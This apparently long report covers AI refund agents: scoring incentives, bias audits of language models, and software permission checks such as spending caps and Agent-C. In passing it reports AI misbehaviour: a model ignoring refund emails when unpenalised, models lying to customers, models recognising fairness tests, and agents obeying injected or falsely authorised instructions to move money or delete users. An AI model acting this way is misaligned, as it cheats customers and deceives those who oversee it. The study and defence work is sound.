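The shop could start by not showing the agent the target. To decide a refund, the agent needs the policy and the facts of the order. It doesn't need the shop's profit or the agent's average rating, which managers can track separately. Withholding these figures adds no expense, but staff must also avoid choosing the agent's instructions by review scores alone.

If the shop does want to score its agent, combining reviews with costs seems like a natural compromise, since one favours leniency and the other strictness. But suppose the shop values a star at *a* points and a dollar at *b* points. Approving a request, instead of refusing it, then changes the total score by

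a × 2.8 − b × 50

because an approval earns 2.8 more stars and costs $50. The result is the same for a justified request and an unjustified one. If it is positive, the best strategy is to approve everything, and if it is negative, the best strategy is to refuse everything. In reality, honest customers are probably angrier about a refusal than dishonest ones, so reviews contain some information about who deserved the money. The shop would have to know how much angrier they are to set the weights correctly.

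A useful pair of measures must depend on whether each decision was right. The shop could have staff recheck random samples of approvals and refusals, and score the agent on the errors in both. If every error counts as a $50 loss, the agent that follows the policy loses nothing, the one that approves everything loses $100,000 a day, and the one that refuses everything loses $400,000 a day.

The penalty for wrongful refusals has to account for the ones that nobody checks. If staff recheck 5% of refusals, each wrongful refusal they find represents about 20, so the shop should deduct $1,000 when they find a wrongly refused $50 refund. If it deducted only $50, a wrongful refusal would save $50 and cost an average of $2.50. Opus 5 ignored refund emails partly because there was no apparent penalty, which suggests that a penalty could change such a model's behaviour. The same reasoning could lead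 it to cheat wherever checks appear to be absent.

Neither Vending-Bench nor KnownLieBench tests this kind of paired measure. Vending-Bench scores every agent only on its bank balance, and KnownLieBench gives the agent an incentive on only one side. Andon Labs could test the idea fairly easily by subtracting unpaid refunds from the final balance and seeing whether Opus 5 or Grok 4.7 then paid them.

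Slightly more evidence supports explicit limits on conduct. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other agents, in which an instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Refund agents may respond differently. The best-supported precaution is to choose the model carefully, since models given identical incentives ranged from never lying to lying in more than half of conversations. Before releasing an agent, a shop can run a small version of KnownLieBench on its own policy, with the same instructions and targets the agent will have at work. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because Claude's treatment of customers improved with Opus 4.8 but had worsened again by Opus 5.

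## Biased decisions and how to measure them

An agent can be accurate overall and still wrongly refuse one group of customers far more often than another. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses 320 of its 8,000 justified requests a day, or 4%. The rate could be 4% in every group, or it could be 2% for a group that makes 6,000 of the requests and 10% for a group that makes the other 2,000.

### How an agent discriminates without knowing anyone's group

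The shop doesn't record its customers' race, religion or disabilities, but the agent reads text that hints at them. One clue is the customer's name, which the agent needs to confirm who is writing. The message may contain others, such as dialect or mistakes typical of someone writing in a second language. A language model learns from its training text which names are common in which groups and what people write about those groups. Its developer's later training may weaken or even reverse the resulting preferences.

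Ordinary business data can have the same effect. If the shop tells its agent to distrust claims of missing parcels from postcodes where many parcels disappear, the agent will distrust honest customers there because of their neighbours' thefts, and in many cities postcodes correlate with ethnicity and income. Food purchases can hint at a customer's religion, and medical supplies at an illness. The agent can disadvantage a group without identifying its members if it treats customers differently because of a purchase history or postcode that is more common in that group.

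Risk flags carry forward the bias of earlier decisions, including fraud detectors' errors. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested a refund agent on a customer whose internal risk flag required a different procedure. They were testing for data leaks, not bias, and the agent had to keep the flag secret. Secrecy makes sense against fraudsters, but an honest customer who doesn't know about a flag can't ask the shop to remove it.

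Suppose the shop's clerks used to wrongly refuse refunds to 5% of honest customers in one group and 10% in another, and the shop flagged everyone they refused. The agent now asks flagged customers for extra proof and refuses the 40% who can't provide it. It treats all flagged customers alike, but it still refuses 2% of honest customers in the first group and 4% in the second. If every refusal renews the flag, this difference can persist long after the clerks have left.

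### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of unfairness. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group, as when an agent approves Emily's refund request but refuses an identical request from Lakisha. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking rule produces markedly worse outcomes for one group. For example, a shop that tries to prevent fake pictures by requiring every customer to photograph damage live in an app will probably exclude older customers more often than younger ones.

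A claim of disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, a concept that is awkward to apply to a language model, while a claim of disparate impact does not. An employer can defend a hiring rule by showing that the job requires it, but still loses if the applicant identifies a less harmful alternative that would have worked as well and the employer refused to adopt it. In the live photo example, one alternative would be to let customers choose to post the kettle back.

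In the US, federal disparate-impact law developed mainly around employment and housing, and it probably doesn't cover refunds. Federal law does ban deliberate racial discrimination in contracts, including shop purchases. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, a close equivalent of disparate impact, in services as well as employment.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies adopted a simple test for disparate impact in hiring in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the shop's agent approves 80% of requests from younger customers and 60% of those from older ones, then

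ratio = 60% / 80% = 0.75

and the agent fails. The rule has no legal force for refunds, but a shop can borrow it as a rough first check.

The ratio does not account for sample size. With 20 customers in each group, 16 approvals against 12 also give 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the agent treated both groups alike. The rule is also lenient when approval rates are high, as they should be for honest customers requesting refunds. If the agent approves 98% of justified requests from one group and 80% from another, the ratio is 0.82 and the agent passes, even though it refuses the second group ten times as often.

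A low ratio doesn't prove that the agent is at fault, because older customers may have sent more requests after the deadline. The shop can allow for this by having staff recheck random samples of decisions and comparing only the wrongful refusals.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to language models' decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage. The ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 test conditions, where Claude Sonnet advanced 64.6% of candidates with Black female names and 50.0% of otherwise identical candidates with White male names, a ratio of 0.77. This result comes from only 24 invented profiles, so it justifies a closer look but is not evidence about any real employer.

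### A counterfactual audit, step by step

A counterfactual audit changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. The method comes from field experiments on employers. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to companies in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

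To audit its refund agent, the shop first collects 1,000 past requests and removes anything that hints at the customer's group. It should favour borderline cases, such as requests with unclear photos, because even a biased agent will probably approve a clear claim. The shop then chooses several names for each group. A name also suggests social class and age, so with only one name per group, the shop could mistake the agent's reaction to that name for a reaction to the group.

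The shop makes two copies of each request that differ only in the name, and sends each copy in a separate conversation. The order lookup must return the same price, date and payment method for both. Suppose the agent decides 940 of the 1,000 pairs alike, approves only the customer with the White name in 40, and approves only the one with the Black name in 20. The gap is 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, uses only the pairs that differ:

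χ² = (|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 6.0

A value this high would occur about 1.4% of the time if the names made no difference. The gap across all the shop's requests is probably smaller than two points, because the sample favours borderline cases. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% probability would take about 4,700 pairs if the agent decided the two requests differently in the same share of pairs.

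A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so the shop should also send some identical copies twice to measure this noise. With more than two groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is wider on average than the gap between two identical runs, even without bias. If the noise in a score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by 1.13σ on average, but the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 2.53σ, or 2.25 times as much. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues overlooked this effect and mistook a spread across six groups that was 2.4 times as wide as the spread between two identical runs for substantial bias, although chance alone explained nearly all of it.

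The last step is to check that the audit could have found a bias if there was one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) added disparities of known size to their data. They reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 and 0.5, but not 0.05 and 0.1. An audit that finds no bias can therefore rule out only biases above a certain size, and a shop should work out that size before it declares its agent fair.

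### What audits with names have found

The direction of the bias has changed since 2023. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs in the US. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their names were typically Black or typically White, and the model had to decide whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. A similar test compared male and female names. The table gives the results for five models in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model favoured Black or female names.

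| Model | Advantage of White names | Advantage of male names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment on 108 large US employers. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female names. Two models released in 2024 had the biggest gaps among them. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured female names by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

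Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias overcorrected at first and later improved. The numbers fit this explanation, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and didn't examine any developer's training.

A model that seems fair in a simple test can still discriminate under realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet screen résumés and instructed them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The models are now old, but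 the result is a good reason to audit a refund agent with its complete instructions.

The best audit of newer models found almost no evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction either.

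Morla and colleagues did find small differences in 2026, in two of the three Claude models they tested and in the older Llama 3.1 8B. Scores differed consistently by name in four of the 34 conditions, all in hiring, and candidates with White male names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The 2026 audits suggest that names have only a weak effect on current models' output in hiring, and that any effect more often favours the groups that human employers have tended to disadvantage.

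Models might behave well in a bias test because they recognise it. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what each one was for. When a request had presented the same application four times side by side under different names, the models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the four applications also differed in quality, and never when the request contained a single application. The models also ranked all four applications equally when they were otherwise identical, even if the only difference was a hobby, so that version of the test did not measure any preference.

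The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first of four applications gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference was within the margin of error. A company that has an agent rank applicants should therefore shuffle them, because an alphabetical list may favour those at the top.

### What audits of writing style have found

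A company can hide a customer's name more easily than the way the customer writes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same set of questions to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking. The models Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered the questions, and in some fields their answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions.

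The models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, but higher salaries to women than to men. They were more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention, which could mean better care or unnecessary visits. The share of affected questions probably overstates the problem for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so a model may have reacted to what people had discussed.

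In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) had ten models compare someone writing in a regional dialect with someone writing in standard German. In one task, the model had to send one writer to a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. All ten models showed bias against dialect speakers, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave them the jobs that require less education. Explicitly labelling a writer as a dialect speaker increased the bias. Because the task forced a choice between two people, it shows which one a model favours but not whether the model would refuse either of them a refund.

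The main objection to all these audits is that their results depend on which clue the researchers use to signal a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled the same groups through first names, dialect, earlier conversations, or a note stating the user's race and gender, and measured how each clue changed the answers compared with a prompt without one.

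When Black and White users had the same kind of clue to their race, the changes in the answers they received correlated at about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.66 for users of the same race with different kinds of clue, so the kind of clue mattered more than the user's race. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit notes often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some clues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

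This result conflicts somewhat with Kearney and colleagues, who found large effects from earlier conversations. The two studies drew partly on the same conversations but used different models, and differences on individual questions can cancel out in an average. The result also limits what the reassuring audits of 2026 show, since they varied only names. A model could pass them and still treat people worse when they write in dialect.

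The objection is strongest against general statements such as "this model is biased against Black people". It matters less to a shop whose agent refuses more requests written in a certain dialect, because those customers lose their refunds whether the model is reacting to their race or their grammar. It makes sense to audit the agent with several kinds of clue and report each result separately.

### Nobody has properly audited refund agents

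No good audit of bias in refund agents appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest is *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 151,200 prompts built from 70 templates. Two templates asked whether to approve a refund and one whether to approve a return. Overall, both models favoured women, younger people and some ethnic backgrounds, including African-American. But three templates out of 70 provide little evidence about refunds, both models are old, and neither was working as an agent with tools and a policy.

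The hiring results don't transfer directly to refunds. Judging which candidates are promising leaves a lot of room for prejudice, whereas a refund usually depends on a date and a payment method. Bias in refunds is more likely when the agent has to decide whether to believe a customer's account of, for example, a cracked kettle. Customers give these accounts in their own words, so the evidence on writing style is probably more relevant to refunds than the evidence on names.

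Customers' own agents could add a bias that the shop's audit would miss. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 by having it play people from different groups in everyday situations. Across 20 situations with a choice between formal and informal communication, the model chose the formal option 39.9% of the time when playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 57.4% when playing White, Black and Asian people. The researchers searched for situations with such differences, so the figures don't show how common these differences are. A personal agent that made similar assumptions about its user might never file the formal request that a refund requires.

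### Mobley v. Workday

The first US lawsuit to broadly challenge AI screening of job applicants, Mobley v. Workday, has not yet produced a finding on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruitment software, in 2023. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were nearly always rejected without an interview.

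Workday denies the claims. It says its technology looks only at qualifications and its tools don't make hiring decisions. If the allegations are true, the harm is greater than with one prejudiced recruiter, because the same software may screen applicants when they try another employer.

In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. The law firm Akin explains in *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* that the court found the applicants' situations similar enough because they all alleged one policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. The bar at this stage is low, and the court looks more closely once both sides have gathered evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Applicants had until 7 March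 2026 to join, according to the law firm Wiggins Childs (2026).

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the lawsuit against Workday, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants outside the state because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

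The latest ruling came on 6 July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. All these rulings decide which claims can go ahead, not whether they are true.

Federal agencies have meanwhile withdrawn from such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which has since disappeared. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

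As of late 2026, an employer should therefore expect little federal action against an agent whose neutral-looking criteria exclude one group. But the order did not repeal any statute, and it doesn't affect claims of disparate treatment. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley is doing, and states can enforce their own laws.

### Hiding the clues

The shop can easily keep names away from the model. Ordinary software can check the customer's identity and pass the model only confirmation that the check succeeded. The name then can't affect the model's decision, and the model doesn't need it to decide about a kettle.

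Other clues to a candidate's race are harder to remove. Karvonen and Marks anonymised résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which have mostly Black students, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models still became biased. In refund requests, the equivalent clue is the customer's way of writing, which is hard to remove because the agent has to read the message.

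A shop can have one model turn each customer's message into a form with the item, the damage and the dates, and a second model decide from the form alone. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed little bias when summarising texts and much more when making decisions, which offers some support for this arrangement. But a form leaves out details that could help an honest customer, and the first model may summarise messages written in dialect less accurately, so the shop would still have to test the arrangement.

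### Instructions and changes inside the model

Telling the model not to discriminate takes almost no effort, but it isn't reliable. The best of Huijzer and Chen's instructions reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed explanation of fair hiring, and the biases still appeared once they added realistic details.

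Changing the model's internal state worked better. The researchers ran the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and averaged its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents gender inside the model. Whenever the model then read a résumé, they shifted its internal state along this direction to the midpoint between the groups.

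This typically reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also worked for the college clues, although the researchers had derived the directions from separate, invented texts. Two of the models lost less than half a percentage point on a general knowledge test, while the Gemma 3 models lost 1 to 3.7 points. A shop can use the method on an open-weight model, but not on Claude or GPT unless the developer offers it. Nobody seems to have tested it on refund decisions or on the models of late 2026.

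Reading the agent's explanations is a poor way to find bias. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models that discriminated gave neutral-sounding written reasons that did not reveal the bias. A person who checks refusals one at a time also has difficulty finding bias, even if they don't tend to copy the agent's advice, because each refusal in a biased pattern can look reasonable on its own.

### Monitoring outcomes without group data

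The shop can look for such patterns by comparing outcomes across many customers, but it needs enough monitoring capacity. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch*, simulated agents that allocated scarce medical resources while another agent audited their decisions. The auditor missed 43.8% of biased outcomes when it had too many cases and 18.4% when it did not. Checking the riskiest cases first, rather than the earliest, raised its coverage from 65.6% to 91.7% with the same capacity. The simulation used only one model and fairly few cases, so the exact figures mean little for a shop.

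Most shops don't know which groups their customers belong to. Not recording race or religion protects customers' privacy and prevents the agent from using that information directly. But without this information, the shop can't calculate an approval rate for each group, so it can't apply the four-fifths rule or notice that wrongful refusals are concentrated in one group.

A counterfactual audit needs no data about real customers and shows whether the agent reacts to a name or a dialect. It doesn't detect the effect of a postcode rule or an old risk flag, because both copies of the request contain the same postcode and flag.

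The shop could guess each customer's group from their name and postcode, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, the agent approves 80% of requests from one and 60% from the other, and the guesses are right 80% of the time. Among customers the shop assigns to the first group, the approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, and among those it assigns to the second, it is 64%. The ratio is 0.84, so the agent seems to pass the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.75.

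If the shop knows how often its guesses are wrong, it can correct the gap. Dividing the apparent 12 points by 0.6 gives the true 20. This works only if the agent treats customers with misleading names the same as the rest of their group. It probably doesn't if it reacts to names, because it then makes the same wrong guesses as the shop.

The shop could avoid guessing by asking a random sample of customers to volunteer their group, and storing the answers where the agent can't read them. With 1,000 answers from each group, it could measure the 20-point gap to within about four points. Detecting a two-point gap would take more than 6,000 answers from each group. Customers who have just been refused a refund may also be less willing to answer.

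## Permissions, spending caps and rule checks in code

A policy in the agent's instructions only makes a forbidden refund less likely. To prevent one, a company can let the model propose a refund and have ordinary software decide whether to pay it. The customer can't persuade the software, because it doesn't read the customer's story. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the company's rules. According to AWS, the gateway blocks every call by default, and the company writes rules to permit particular calls.

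This works only if the gateway is the agent's only way to move money. An agent that also has a password for the payment system, or can run its own commands on the shop's servers, can pay a refund without passing any check.

### Only the tools the task needs

Under the principle of least privilege, an account has only the permissions its task requires. The shop's refund agent needs to look up orders, request refunds and escalate cases. It doesn't need to delete customers or issue store credit, so the shop should leave those tools out instead of telling the model not to use them.

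Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested role-based limits on tool access in simulated support work with 15 tools and six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one setup, the model had every tool from the start. In another, called Skilder, it had to load a role from a list, such as "Tier 1 Support", and could then call only that role's tools. After an ordinary support request, the simulated user told the agent to delete some users and said a manager had approved it verbally. Models with every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials. No model using Skilder did so, because a support session could not load the administrator role.

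The extra step made the models less reliable on four kinds of ordinary task. They succeeded in 198 of 240 trials with Skilder and 229 with the full list, mainly because two weaker models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed to load a role and use its tools correctly when using Skilder. Stettler and colleagues sell Skilder and tested a simulation of it, which is reason for some caution about their figures. A shop whose agent does only refunds can get the same protection from a short, fixed list of tools.

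### Caps, order of steps and separation of duties

In another of these tests, a user asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, a request the agent should have passed to a person. With no limit in the software, the models paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Skilder's limit of $500 per refund stopped every larger payment, but the models still wrongly paid $500 nine times, although the customer had not agreed to a partial refund.

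Some policies allow a refund only after other steps. Stettler and colleagues gave the models a policy that required them to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit before paying anything. Models that had every tool and could read the policy paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. When software checked the log for the missing steps before releasing a refund, no model paid too early, and complete successes rose from 20 to 27. The software blocked a refund in eight of those trials, and in six of them the model then took the missing steps and paid a valid refund.

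Companies have long required one person to request a payment and another to release it, so that a dishonest clerk can't do both. The shop can apply this separation of duties to its agent. The agent submits a request, and a payment service with its own password looks up the order and releases the money. The agent must not be able to edit the records that the service checks. If it could change a purchase date, it could make a kettle bought 45 days ago eligible for a refund and then request one. Having a second agent release the money is a weaker safeguard, since it may miss the same problems as the first.

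Approvals need the same separation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule checker in which customers confirm an action on a separate screen. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works once. If a message claims that the customer has already agreed, the checker does not treat it as evidence.

### The shop's policy as seven checks

The table shows the shop's refund policy as a set of checks, with three requests run through them. All three customers want the money back on the original card and have had no other refunds this month.

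| Check | If it fails | $40 kettle, day 12 | $40 kettle, day 45 | $180 coffee machine, day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The order belongs to the logged-in customer | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. The purchase was at most 30 days ago | Block | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3. The money goes to the original payment method | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Total refunds on the order do not exceed the price paid | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
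| 5. This refund is at most $100 | Escalate | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 6. The customer's refunds over 30 days, including this one, are at most $200 | Escalate | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 7. The agent's refunds today, including this one, are at most $450,000 | Escalate | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Result** | | **Approved** | **Blocked** | **Escalated** |

The software takes only the order number, the amount and the destination from the model and looks up everything else in the shop's records. Blocking takes priority over escalation, so the software rejects a refund request for a 45-day-old coffee machine without sending it to staff.

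The shop also has to decide what happens when a record is missing. Sankar and colleagues' checker denies any action whose data is missing or malformed, which is much safer than allowing it. For refunds, escalating the request would be fairer than refusing it, because a customer whose parcel the courier lost may have an incomplete record through no fault of their own.

A blocked agent may do better if the software tells it why. In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, agents without a checker to block forbidden calls completed 72.7% of tasks but made at least 33 forbidden changes. With the checker, they made none. They completed 68.9% of tasks when it only reported that the call had not gone through, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, though this difference could be chance.

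Software can sometimes find a correction for a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that the checker had blocked because of a wrong value and searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. They found one for 88 of the blocked calls, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method.

### Why a cap on each refund is not enough

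If the shop had only the $100 limit on each refund, a customer with a convincing story could ask for 40 refunds of $100 and collect $4,000 without exceeding it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result from a test that hid malicious instructions in the data a simulated banking agent read. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B sent $40,000 in four payments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question. The payments passed the rule checks because the recipient was already in the account's history and no rule limited the total.

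Suppose the shop caps each refund at *c*, each customer's refunds at *C* and each day's refunds at *D*. If dishonest customers use *m* accounts to obtain *n* refunds over *t* days, then

loss ≤ the smallest of n × c, m × C and t × D

With only the first cap, the loss has no limit, because *n* can grow indefinitely. Under check 6, the customer who wanted 40 refunds gets two, worth $200, and the third request goes to a person. Someone with 50 accounts could still collect $10,000, so the shop should count refunds by payment card or delivery address, since new ones are harder to get than new email addresses.

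The daily cap covers all customers together. The shop's justified refunds come to about $400,000 a day, so a cap of $450,000 leaves room for roughly $50,000 in wrong ones. The cap is a crude defence because, if thieves use it up by noon, honest customers have to wait for a member of staff for the rest of the day. A stop triggered by an unusual total could act earlier.

The software needs a memory to enforce running totals. According to AWS, its standard rules consider only the current request, but its newer rule language, Dogwood, also considers the session's history. Dogwood expresses what a sequence of tool calls "is allowed to add up to" (InfoQ, 2026). Session history is not enough for check 6, however, because a customer can start a new conversation for every request. The shop has to store the customer's total in its own database.

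If two requests arrive at the same moment, both may be checked against the same $100 total and pass, even if together they exceed the limit. Sankar and colleagues' software avoids this by recording each action before it runs and counting it against the limit until the result is known. It also doesn't automatically retry an action whose result is unknown, since a retry could issue a second refund if the payment system was only late in confirming the first.

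### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, presented in December 2025, to enforce rules that depend on what an agent has already done. Its rule language can require one action before or after another, require a whole sequence, or set a condition for every use of a tool. In this notation, the shop could require an identity check before each refund like this:

`Before(refund(order = a), True, check_identity(order = b), a == b)`

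This means that before refunding order *a*, the agent must have checked the customer's identity for an order *b*, and *a* and *b* must be the same order. The condition "True" applies the rule to every refund, but a narrower condition could limit it to large refunds, for example. A complete version would also require that the identity check succeeded. Rules can also use the company's live records, such as how the customer paid.

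Agent-C keeps a list of all the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, their results and the relevant records at the time. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. The call goes ahead if the constraint solver Z3 finds a way to continue from there that satisfies every rule.

When a rule requires a later step, Agent-C checks whether the agent can still take it. If the agent has to close every file it opens, an open file doesn't break the rule while the agent can still close it. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

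Agent-C blocks every tool call that breaks a rule. With an open-weight model, it deletes the rejected call and generates another, making the same violation less likely. It has less control over closed models such as Claude, so it sends them the whole input again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message with the probable reasons at the next step.

Agent-C also stopped the PayPal refund that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted. Refunds could go only to the order's payment method or a gift card, so the agent refused the request and passed the case to a person.

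However, the condition is looser than the policy it translates. The policy allows only a gift card the customer already has, while the printed condition accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Unless another rule or the refund tool prevents it, a refund to a stranger's gift card would go through and count as conforming.

Overall, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures match an average over 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. The table shows only the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also broke no rule.

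| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row, as expected, because the software blocks every call that breaks a rule. The more informative result is that the agents also completed more tasks. An agent that breaks a rule usually fails the τ-bench task anyway, but one that Agent-C stops in time can still find the right action. The gains are small, and the largest, 4.8 points, amounts to two or three of the 50 airline tasks.

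Agent-C helped more on the adversarial tasks. Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 5 of the 17 retail tasks without Agent-C, while neither model completed any harmful actions with it.

Agent-C is fairly slow. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without any checks. Simpler rule checks avoid most of this delay. The ones Yu and colleagues built took about three millionths of a second per decision.

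### Checks by a second language model

A company could instead have a second model read the policy and check each tool call against it, which avoids having to translate the policy into code. Kamath and colleagues tried this on agents running open-weight models, using DynaGuard, the small model that let the Sofia Li lookup through. Average conformance rose from 37.8% to 73.8%. But with Qwen3-32B, the share of retail tasks completed fell from 25.5% to 9.6%, presumably because DynaGuard also blocked many legitimate calls.

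Stronger models make much better checkers. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had a second copy of the agent's model read the whole conversation before each write action. They argue that code can't judge many rules from a tool call alone. They count 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy, such as the customer's agreement to a booking, that depend on the conversation or on earlier steps. The table shows the share of airline tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts.

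| Agent | No checker | Code checks | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks in this comparison could not see the conversation, and they made two of the three agents worse by blocking legitimate changes. They were also more limited than Agent-C, which tracks earlier steps. The second model also depended on seeing the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a simpler version of that model, the agent failed in all 104 conversations that called for a change. Asking GPT-5.4 to recheck its own calls raised its score only to 50%, so some of the benefit came from having a separate checker.

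Yu and colleagues compared using a second model as the checker with using code that tracks earlier steps, and found no significant difference in task success. The second model required 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and made the average conversation 74% longer. When a cheaper local model did the checking, only 16% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts, half as many as with code.

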